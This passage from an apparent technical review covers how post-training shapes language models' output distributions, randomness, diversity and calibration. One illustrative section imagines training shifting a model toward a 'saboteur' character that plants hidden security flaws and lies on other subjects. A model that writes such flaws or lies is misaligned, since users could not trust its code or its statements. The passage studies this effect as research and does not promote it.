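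Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own models after 20 training passes through a set of maths problems. The models trained without a KL penalty did better on tests similar to the training problems but collapsed on the much harder Apex2025 problems.

There are two reasons to be careful with such results. First, if a program checks only the final answer, lucky guesses are more likely to succeed when k is large. A model that guesses at random among 1,000 possible numbers has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Second, the formula describes each training prompt separately and doesn't cover new problems. A model could match the tilted distribution on every training prompt and still do worse than the base model elsewhere. So a crossover on new problems shows that the model lost something useful, but it can't show that training missed its optimum.

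Better accuracy doesn't show that training has filtered the base model either, because training might instead have sharpened the distribution, making likely answers more likely whether or not they are correct. Karan and Du (2025) sampled from a sharpened base model without any further training and reported gains in reasoning close to those from reinforcement learning. Sharpening helps when correct answers are already the most likely ones, which isn't the case in Dymetman's example. There, squaring the five base probabilities and rescaling them reduces the probability of a correct answer from 50% to 42%, while filtering raises it to 100%.

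### Training for the whole distribution

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use the filtered model as an explicit training target and argue that the direction of the KL divergence matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, KL(q‖p_β), which heavily penalises a model for writing text that is very unlikely under the target but does little to prevent it from leaving out some good answers. The forward KL, which puts the target first, penalises these omissions.

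If p* is the filtered model, the forward KL, KL(p*‖q), is 0.07 for Dymetman's varied candidate and 0.91 for the concentrated one, so the varied candidate is clearly closer by this measure. But the reverse KL, KL(q‖p*), is infinite for both, because each sometimes gives wrong answers, which have zero probability under the filtered model.

The method of Kruszewski and colleagues includes a setting α that moves between the two directions. It first estimates the base model's success rate on a problem by sampling, which gives the target probability p*(y) of any correct answer. The training signal for an answer is then

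(p*(y)/q(y))^(1−α) − 1

with a cap on very large values. The table applies this formula to the concentrated candidate.

| Answer | Target | Current model | Signal at α = 0 | Signal at α = 0.5 | Signal at α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 44% | 5% | 7.80 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 36% | 88% | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.01 |
| 4 and 5 (wrong) | 0% | 1% each | −1 | −1 | −1 |

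At α = 0 (the forward KL), training pushes the model strongly towards correct answers it gives too rarely, and also pushes it away from the one it gives too often. At α = 0.99, the push depends almost entirely on whether an answer is correct, as in ordinary RLVR without a penalty. Rejection sampling can also be used to train towards the filtered model. If a program keeps only the correct samples from the base model, SFT on them minimises the forward KL.

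Kruszewski and colleagues tested their method in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof, so a lucky final answer doesn't count. Low values of α gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods they compared, and high values gave the highest pass@1. The filtered model would be best at both, because it would solve on its first attempt every problem the base model can solve at all. No setting of α was best at both, so even training aimed at the filtered model doesn't reach it.

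### Sampling from the posterior without training

If the optimum is a posterior, one can also try to sample from it without changing the model's weights. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri et al., 2026) does this for agents, models that act in several steps and use tools. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel. A second, smaller network predicts how much reward each copy is likely to earn, and at certain steps the method drops unpromising copies and duplicates promising ones. With enough copies and perfect predictions, a run drawn according to the copies' final importance weights would be a sample from the tilted distribution.

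Hwang and colleagues tested the method in an online shop, a set of science experiments and a crafting game. It beat prompting-based methods and, given enough computation, outperformed GRPO. These results suggest that the tilted distribution is a useful target. They are weaker evidence that the method reaches it, because the predictor is trained on average future reward, which simplifies the exact formula, and the method also allows picking the single best run instead of drawing one at random.

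For agents, Bayes' rule and reinforcement learning can lead to different optima, because success may depend on luck. Suppose an agent is initially equally likely to choose a safe action with a reward of 0.5 or a gamble with a 40% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise no reward. At β = 0.1, reinforcement learning gives the gamble a probability of 27%, because its average reward is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. The Bayesian update tilts complete runs, including their outcomes, and gives the gamble a probability of 98%, because most of the weight goes to runs in which the gamble succeeded. Korbak's equivalence holds for a chatbot's answer because all the randomness comes from the model. It can fail when some of the randomness comes from the environment, because training can change how often the agent gambles but not how often the gamble succeeds.

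### An update over characters

A looser version of the Bayesian interpretation applies the update to characters instead of answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, considers the hypothesis that RLHF works like conditioning a predictor. The trained model would still predict text, but only text that raters would approve of. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) propose the related persona selection model, in which post-training selects the Assistant from the characters a base model can portray and then refines that character.

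The training answers count as evidence about which character is writing. Suppose a base model assigns a 99% probability to the writer being a well-meaning programmer and 1% to a saboteur. The programmer writes code with a hidden security flaw 10% of the time, by mistake, and the saboteur does so 80% of the time. Each training example with such a flaw multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 8, so after three examples the saboteur's probability is 84%. Real training consists of many small adjustments, so the number of examples is only illustrative.

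The character version predicts how the model will respond to prompts that weren't in the training data. If the saboteur also lies about other subjects, training on flawed code should make the model less honest in general. The formula for answers doesn't predict this, because each prompt has its own tilted distribution. The character version also predicts that the effect of training depends on the reason for an answer. If every training prompt asks for flawed code to use in a security course, the programmer is as likely as the saboteur to write it, so the odds between them don't change.

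One could test this by training copies of a model on the same flawed code, with and without a legitimate reason for the flaws in the prompt, and then asking both about unrelated subjects. A difference in honesty would support the character version over one in which the model only learned to write certain strings. Showing that the model follows Bayes' rule would also require independent estimates of the priors and likelihoods, which are hard to get because nobody has a list of the characters in a base model. A strict Bayesian update can't create a character that had no prior probability, so if refinement gives the Assistant traits that none of those characters had, it does more than select among them.

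## Random draws and repeated judgements

When a model estimates a quantity, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, it might spread its probability over all the plausible values, so that the sampler draws a different one each time. Or it might put nearly all its probability on one best estimate. Psychologists use a method called iterated learning to uncover people's prior expectations, but it works only if the answers are random draws. If a language model always gives its best estimate, the method can yield a prior that the model doesn't have.

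### Iterated learning

In iterated learning, one person sees some data and makes an estimate. The experimenter uses that estimate to generate new data, shows only those data to the next person, and so on. Linguists first used the method to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied it to GPT-4.

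In a coin task, GPT-4 received the result of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. For example, if it predicted 40, a program simulated 10 flips of a coin with a 40% chance of heads, and GPT-4 received that result in a new prompt.

Let h be a hypothesis, such as the coin's chance of heads, and d the data. Suppose every answer is a random draw from the posterior p(h | d), always with the same prior p(h). If the answers in one round follow the prior, the data they generate have the distribution p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h), where the sum runs over all hypotheses. The probability of answer h in the next round is then

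Σ_d p(h | d) p(d) = p(h)

So once the answers follow the prior, they continue to follow it, and under mild conditions a chain of answers converges to the prior from any starting point. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. An experimenter can run many chains, ignore the early rounds and estimate the prior from the final answers.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1. In the coin task, the final estimates clustered near 0% and 100%. For everyday quantities such as lifespans and cake baking times, GPT-4's most common answers matched those from earlier experiments with people. They also used the method on questions with no known human prior and got a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI.

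Zhu and Griffiths checked one recovered prior, about the strength of causes, by using it to predict other judgements by GPT-4. Compared with a flat prior, it reduced the typical error from 0.21 to 0.19 for causes that produce an effect, but raised it from 0.26 to 0.27 for causes that prevent one. These results support the method only weakly. They also say that the method depends on GPT-4 choosing answers in proportion to their posterior probability.

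### A chain that remembers its start

If the coin result reflects GPT-4's prior, that prior is odd, because it puts most of its probability on coins that nearly always land on the same side. Cui and Yu (2025) offer another explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*. A model that simply reports the observed proportion would produce the same pattern.

Suppose the first prompt reports 3 heads in 10 flips, and the model predicts 30 in 100. The program then simulates 10 flips of a coin with a 30% chance of heads. This might give 4 heads, so the next prediction is 40. The number of heads changes randomly until it reaches 0 or 10, then stays there, because a simulated coin with a 0% or 100% chance of heads always lands the same way.

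Each round's expected number of heads equals the number in the round before, so the average over many chains remains 3. But every chain eventually ends at 0 or 10, which gives

3 = 10 × P(all heads)

The chance of ending at all heads is therefore 0.3, and the chance of ending at all tails is 0.7. A start of 8 heads would give 0.8 and 0.2. The final distribution reflects where the experimenter started the chains and contains no information about a prior.

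Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. If GPT-4 had always reported the observed proportion, about two-thirds of the chains would have reached 0% or 100% heads within 12 rounds, with both outcomes equally common. That would look very much like a prior favouring extremely biased coins.

To tell the two cases apart, Cui and Yu propose changing the start. If the final distribution stays the same, they classify the model's answers as probably stochastic, and otherwise as probably deterministic. They tested six post-trained models at temperature 1.

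| Model | Final estimates in the coin task | Depended on the start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% or 100%, in the proportions the formula gives | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Nearly all at 100% | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Concentrated at 0% | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A bell shape around 50% | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low | No |

GPT-4o avoided predicting 0 heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads. Gemma avoided predicting all heads. Cui and Yu suggest that both models may be nearly deterministic except after a run of all heads or all tails, which would mean that Cui and Yu's test misclassifies both models. They didn't test the older GPT-4, so their explanation of Zhu and Griffiths' result is plausible but unconfirmed.

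In a second task, the models estimated how long a man of a given age would live, and a program drew the next man's age at random between 1 and that estimate. Each of the six models ended with the same distribution whatever the starting age, so Cui and Yu classified them all as stochastic on this task.

### A deterministic Bayesian

That classification is unsafe, because a deterministic model's chain can forget its start too. Suppose a model begins with a flat prior, in which every chance of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and always reports the mean of its posterior. After h heads in 10 flips, that mean is

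(h + 1) / 12

Given 3 heads, this model answers 33.3% every time. After a round with h heads, the expected number of heads in the next round is 10(h + 1)/12, which reduces the distance from 5 by one-sixth. A chain that starts at 3 heads has an expected 4.8 heads after 12 rounds. The estimates always lie between 8.3% and 91.7%, so no chain gets stuck at 0 or 10 heads. Cui and Yu's criterion would classify the model as stochastic, although it always gives the same answer to the same question.

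The chain doesn't recover the prior either. In the long run, its estimates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, compared with 29 for the flat prior.

The criterion can also fail in the other direction. A model prompted for the number of heads in 100 flips might answer as if it had simulated them, using the observed proportion as the probability of heads. Its answers would vary from run to run, but their average would still equal the previous round's proportion, so the chain would end at all heads with probability 0.3, as before.

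| How the model answers after 3 heads in 10 flips | Answers to the repeated question | Does the chain forget its start? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the observed proportion | Always 30% | No |
| Simulates 100 flips with that proportion | Vary around 30%, standard deviation 5 points | No |
| Reports the posterior mean | Always 33.3% | Yes |
| Draws from the posterior | Vary around 33.3%, standard deviation 13 points | Yes |

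If the result depends on the starting point, the model isn't drawing its answers from a posterior with an ordinary prior, so Cui and Yu's claim about GPT-4o mini is sound with respect to Gibbs sampling. But if the result doesn't depend on the starting point, the answers may be either random or fixed. In the lifespan task, a model that always predicted 80 for men under 75, and current age plus five for anyone older, would be classified as stochastic even though its answers are fixed.

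A more direct test is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how much its answers vary. But getting the same answer every time wouldn't be evidence against Bayesian beliefs, because Bayes' rule determines how probable each hypothesis is and doesn't specify which number to report when someone wants a single estimate. If the penalty for a wrong estimate is the square of the error, the posterior mean minimizes the expected penalty, and a random draw from the posterior has twice that expected penalty.

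### Asking for a random number

Some requests call for a random draw. If a user asks for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the model should give each number the same probability. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) gave this request to Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions of it until they had 1,500 valid answers from each. Three came from the Tülu 3 recipe (after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe), and the fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

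The base model came fairly close to an even spread, although 7 was its most common number. Post-training strengthened this bias towards 7. By a standard measure, the post-trained models were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time, while the SFT version came closest to an even spread of the four post-trained models. People also favour 7 when they try to pick a random number.

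West and Potts then raised the temperature of the smaller post-trained models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers these models produced were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added entropy came from tokens that weren't valid answers.

When the models wrote ten numbers in one reply, the totals became much more even. At 70 billion parameters, the three Tülu versions had more even totals than the base model, but they did this by rarely repeating a number. In a truly random sequence of ten numbers from 0 to 10, three repeats is the most common result, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. Three repeats was also the most common result for the base model, while every post-trained model most often produced none.

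Predictability is a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors, and a hiding game with seven hiding places, against a program that had access to the probabilities of the model's next move and countered the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hiding game |
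|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

A real opponent would have to estimate the probabilities from past moves, so these losses are close to a worst case. Still, the base and SFT models ranked above the rest in rock-paper-scissors at both model sizes. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

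### Tests on newer models

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in Olmo 3. They turned off the written reasoning, asked the model for a random digit, and read the first token's probabilities directly.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 5.9% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 12.4% | 10.0% | 11.7% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
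| Think | 0.6% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 69.4% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The effective number of digits is 9.6 for the base model and 2.7 for Think, out of a possible 10. Think normally reasons before it answers, so answering without reasoning is unfamiliar to it. But Gu and colleagues also tested reasoning models with reasoning on, and the answers were still far from evenly distributed.

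Most of these studies use a pass-or-fail test, which hides the size of the difference. The chi-squared statistic is the squared gap between each digit's observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count and summed over all digits. Over 1,024 draws, a truly random source averages 9, and a result above about 22 fails at the 1% level. Draws with the base model's probabilities would average about 83, and draws with Think's about 4,250. Both fail, so failing doesn't by itself show that post-training has done any damage.

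In the largest of the recent surveys, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions with 1,000 draws each. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed on one distribution and the best passed on six. The study doesn't compare base models with their post-trained versions, so it shows that current models have the problem but not whether post-training caused it.

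Numbers generated in a single reply probably match the target distribution better because the model can adjust for earlier ones. This improves how often each number appears, but it doesn't make the sequence random. Gu and colleagues found long lists that repeated the same pattern every ten numbers.

They also set up a case where uneven draws would do harm. Three recent Gemini models chose which of four servers to inspect, with instructions to pick each equally often so that an attacker couldn't exploit any pattern. An attacker succeeds 75% of the time against perfectly random inspections, but one who knew which server a model inspected least, and attacked that one, would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

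### Describing a distribution without drawing from it

Gu and colleagues report that the models' written reasoning generally describes the requested distribution correctly, but their final answers don't follow it.

Models make random draws much better when the prompt supplies the randomness. One prompt gave the number 0.639 and asked for a random choice among seven colours. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7, got about 4.5, and correctly chose the fifth colour. With a new random number in each prompt, Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more passed the test for digits, and those with 8 billion or more also passed the test for a bell curve. Given the code for a pseudorandom number generator and a seed, models could work through its steps without running it, but when they had to choose the seed themselves, they kept choosing the same few.

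So these models can carry out a deterministic calculation on a random number but can't reliably generate the number. At temperature 1, sampling would produce uniformly random digits if the model gave every digit the same probability, but Think's distribution is too uneven for that.

A model can instead run code to make random draws, but the results may still not vary. Gemini models wrote programs that called a standard random number generator, and the environment that ran them apparently used the same seed each time. The results varied only after the prompt told the models to set the seed from something like the current time, and older versions didn't always follow that instruction. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists another option called String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that uses random strings as the source of randomness.

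### Do raters reward typical text?

It isn't obvious why post-training should favour one digit. A rater who sees the answer "7" can't tell whether it came from a fair draw. If raters gave every digit the same score, the tilted distribution from the previous section would keep the base model's odds.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters don't score equally good answers equally, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. They call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

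r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p₀(y)

Here r_true(y) is the real quality of answer y, p₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the tilted distribution gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, training then raises the base probabilities to a power greater than 1. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the power is 3, so an answer that was 10 times as likely as another becomes 1,000 times as likely.

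Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score, but raters tended to find the one with the higher base-model probability more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

These estimates don't show that the bias is irrational, or that it is the main cause of mode collapse. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so one can't put 0.57 directly into the formula to predict how much a model's outputs will narrow.

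The digit results only partly fit the formula. In Llama, 7 was already the base model's most common number, and post-training made it even more common, as the formula predicts. In Olmo 3, the base model gave 4 a slightly higher probability than 3, and raising both to the same power would keep 4 more likely. Yet Think gives 3 about 16 times the probability of 4. Ratings also can't explain why Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety during SFT.

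### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than for one joke. They reason that a narrowed model still gives the most typical response to each request, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method increased semantic diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The table shows average scores across models, as percentages.

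| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list produced most of the gain, about 60% for stories and 90% for jokes. Human raters saw the same pattern for jokes. For poems and stories, they noticed little difference between separate answers and a plain list, but a larger difference when the prompt asked for probabilities.

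*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) is less favourable, concluding that the method does about as well as asking for all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them within 100 attempts when asked plainly, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities instead raised a small Llama model's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8%. It may therefore help more with style and plot than with listing facts.

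With Verbalized Sampling, the model describes a distribution by listing answers with their probabilities. If the user wants one random answer, a program, rather than the model, has to pick it from the list. The stated probabilities can be wrong.

### Simulated survey respondents

When a model stands in for survey respondents, answers that vary less than real people's can distort the results in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose 55% of city residents and 45% of rural residents support a new tax, and the two groups are the same size. A model that always gives each group's majority view will report 100% support in the city and 0% in rural areas. The overall figure is still 50%, so a researcher who checks only the total will miss that a 10-point difference between the groups has become a 100-point one.

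The answers would also look far more certain than they are. If 1,000 simulated city residents all say yes, the usual formula for sampling error gives zero.

Models may fail to reproduce a distribution even when they can describe it correctly. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could describe the distribution of opinions in a group but couldn't sample from it. Zhao, Du and Wang found the same kind of failure even when they supplied the percentages. They asked six models for 1,000 separate descriptions of a person in a coat, with targets for gender and ethnicity taken from the US census, and the models systematically missed the targets. This matters for simulated surveys, which have to begin with a realistic mix of people.

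Zhang and colleagues compared simulated behaviour with data from an earlier experiment, in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to a children's charity and each donation was recorded. Models played the person being asked. In Verbalized Sampling, the model proposed several replies at each turn and the simulation picked one at random. This produced a distribution of donations closer to the human one than ordinary prompts did. GPT-4.1 with this method did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on the real conversations, but the simulated people still wrote in a more complicated style than the real ones.

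None of these tests compares a base model's survey answers with those of its post-trained version, so they don't show how much of the distortion comes from post-training. A base model might give a better spread of answers and still represent the population poorly, since the people who write on the web aren't a representative sample of it.

A long survey has too many possible sets of answers for a model to list with percentages, but a researcher can simulate each respondent one answer at a time. The researcher asks the model for percentages on the first question, draws an answer with a random number generator, and includes that answer in the prompt when asking for percentages on the second question. This allows answers to different questions to be correlated. The simulated survey can be only as accurate as the model's percentages.

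## Calibration of answer probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. These probabilities come from the next-token distribution, not from percentages the model writes out. Base models are often close to calibrated on factual questions. Post-training usually makes the probabilities too high, but a simple rescaling can often remove most of the error.

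### Measuring the error

To measure calibration, researchers need a confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is correct. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is usually the probability of the option that the model ranks first. Researchers sort the answers by confidence, often into ten bins that are each 10 percentage points wide, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against the average confidence. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

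Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a model assigns 95% confidence to 100 answers and 80 of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points. If it assigns 60% confidence to another 100 answers and 58 are right, the gap is 2 points. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 8.5 points.

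Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right, and from sharpness, which is how close the confidences are to 0% or 100%. In the table, three made-up models each answer the same 100 questions and get the same 70 right.

| Model | Confidence | ECE (points) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every question | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 50% on the rest (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
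| C | 99% and 80% on the same two groups | 19.5 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences don't indicate which answers to check. Model B is sharper and more useful. Model C separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as B does, but its confidences are distorted. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can reach an ECE of 0 by always reporting its average accuracy, as A does, and that ECE depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is best when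 the confidence equals the true probability. Calibration is also a much weaker requirement than following Bayes' rule, since A is calibrated without using any evidence.

### What temperature does to a confidence

Dividing a model's scores by a temperature T can close the 15-point gap in the first example. If each question has two options, this divides the log odds by T. A confidence of 95% has log odds of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and 80% has log odds of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A temperature of 2.94/1.39, or about 2.1, turns 95% into 80%. It also turns 99% into 90% and 60% into 55%. The highest-scoring option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

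The correction lowers the average log loss on those 100 answers from 0.64 to 0.50. A model in pretraining could therefore reduce its loss by closing any systematic gap between its confidence and its accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction that depends only on its confidence, such as lowering the top answer's probability wherever it is 95%, would reduce its log loss. They assume that pretraining finds such corrections when they are easy for the network to learn, which is plausible but unproven for real language models.

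A reward of 1 for each right answer favours certainty instead, as it did with the biased coin. If the model samples its answers to the same 100 questions, lowering its confidence from 95% to 80% would close the calibration gap but reduce the share of right answers from 77% to 68%.

### GPT-4 and the reports that followed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. Its two reliability diagrams cover part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. The two models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams, so the loss of calibration doesn't seem to reflect a change in ability. The diagrams don't separate the effects of different stages of post-training.

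These errors look small because they cover the probabilities of all four options, not just the top answer. A model that always assigns 100% probability to its top answer and is right 86% of the time is off by 14 points on its top answers but by only 7 points across all options.

Post-trained models can also differ greatly in calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 and only 55% of the time for GPT-3.5. This compares two different models, so it can't show how post-training affected the calibration of either.

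Developers now seldom publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Most of the evidence about post-training therefore comes from open models, whose base versions outside researchers can test.

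### The chat format and the weights

People usually test base models on plain text and post-trained models in a chat format, so comparing the two mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates these effects by also testing the post-trained models on plain text. The table gives ECE on MMLU in percentage points.

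| Model | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Changing the weights added 13.1 points on average and the chat format added another 2.7, so the weights account for about five-sixths of the increase. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with the new weights and 1.1 with the format. The chat prompts also had slightly different wording, and the study didn't test base models in the chat format, so the 2.7 points don't isolate the format's effect.

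The paper says its ECE covers all four options, but some of the values are too high for that. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time in the chat format, and an overconfident model with that accuracy could have an ECE of at most about 21 points across all options. The values look more like calibration errors for the top answer alone. Either way, the comparison between columns should hold.

Even without the chat format, a multiple-choice question that ends in "Answer:" calls for an answer, so it resembles the situations that post-training covers. This may be why so much of the overconfidence remained on plain text, even though Llama's next-token entropy was much higher on web text than on its own chat answers.

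In another experiment, the researchers placed each of the four options in either the assistant's or the user's part of a conversation, then asked the model whether that answer was correct and measured the probability of "true". On average, this probability was 15.8 points higher and the ECE was 9.8 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's part. For GPT-5.2, both differences were about 8 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". The model would have chosen at most one of the four options, so position alone raised the probability of "true" even for answers it would not have given. They attribute the bias to the fact that a model is normally confident in the answers it generates, which does not apply here because the researchers supplied the answers. Moving the answer to the user's part before asking about it is an easy way to reduce the error.

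### Fine-tuning in one language, overconfidence in others

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also uses log loss, so it might preserve calibration. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning three base models, without any reward-based training, on two public sets of instructions and answers, OpenHermes and the Tülu 3 mixture. They evaluated the models on GlobalMMLU, which has the same questions in 42 languages. The table gives the average ECE in points.

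| Model | Base | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tülu 3 | Tülu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

Llama's accuracy rose by less than one point while its expected calibration error (ECE) tripled. In Yoruba, which didn't appear in the fine-tuning data, confidence increased but accuracy stayed the same.

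The "smoothed" columns show the effect of label smoothing. At the rate used here, smoothing lowers the training target for each token of the reference answer from 100% to about 90% and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens. It removed most of the added error and changed accuracy by no more than a few tenths of a point on this test.

So training with log loss keeps a model calibrated only on text similar to its training data. A model can be well calibrated about the next token in a reference answer and still be overconfident on exam questions in Yoruba. The large difference between the two datasets for Gemma also suggests that the choice of answers affects calibration, as it did the diversity of outputs.

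Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. On MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages, SFT reduced Mistral's ECE from 15.0 points to about 13. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared the calibration of image-and-text models before and after fine-tuning, and found that it improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

### Calibration over meanings

Outside multiple-choice tests, a model may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and other wordings of the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where necessary. The semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model should be right on 70% of the questions with that confidence.

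More than 650 calibration tests covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

One study compared training methods using three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly the worst calibrated. This fits the theory, because the DPO loss isn't a proper scoring rule. However, the study covers only one family of models, and the multilingual results show that SFT alone can also harm calibration.

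Writing out reasoning before answering disturbed calibration even in base models, making them underconfident on maths problems. Suppose that on each of many problems, a model gets the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts, and the other 20 attempts give various wrong answers. Its confidence in the most common answer is 60%, but that answer is right nearly every time. The same effect made majority voting so useful for the base version of Olmo 3.

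Nakkiran and colleagues propose that pretraining can correct a model's confidence only if the network can predict the distribution of its final answers before it generates the first token. This is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but usually not for a long calculation, where the model needs to reason to find a result it couldn't give immediately. To test this, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Across Qwen2.5 base models and answer styles, calibration was better where the add-on predicted well. This supports their explanation, although it is a correlation.

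The probability of the final answer's token shows how well the answer follows from the preceding reasoning, but may not indicate much about whether the answer is right. For example, after the text "17 + 25 = 43, so the answer is", a model may well give "43" nearly all the probability, although the correct sum is 42.

### Repair with a single temperature

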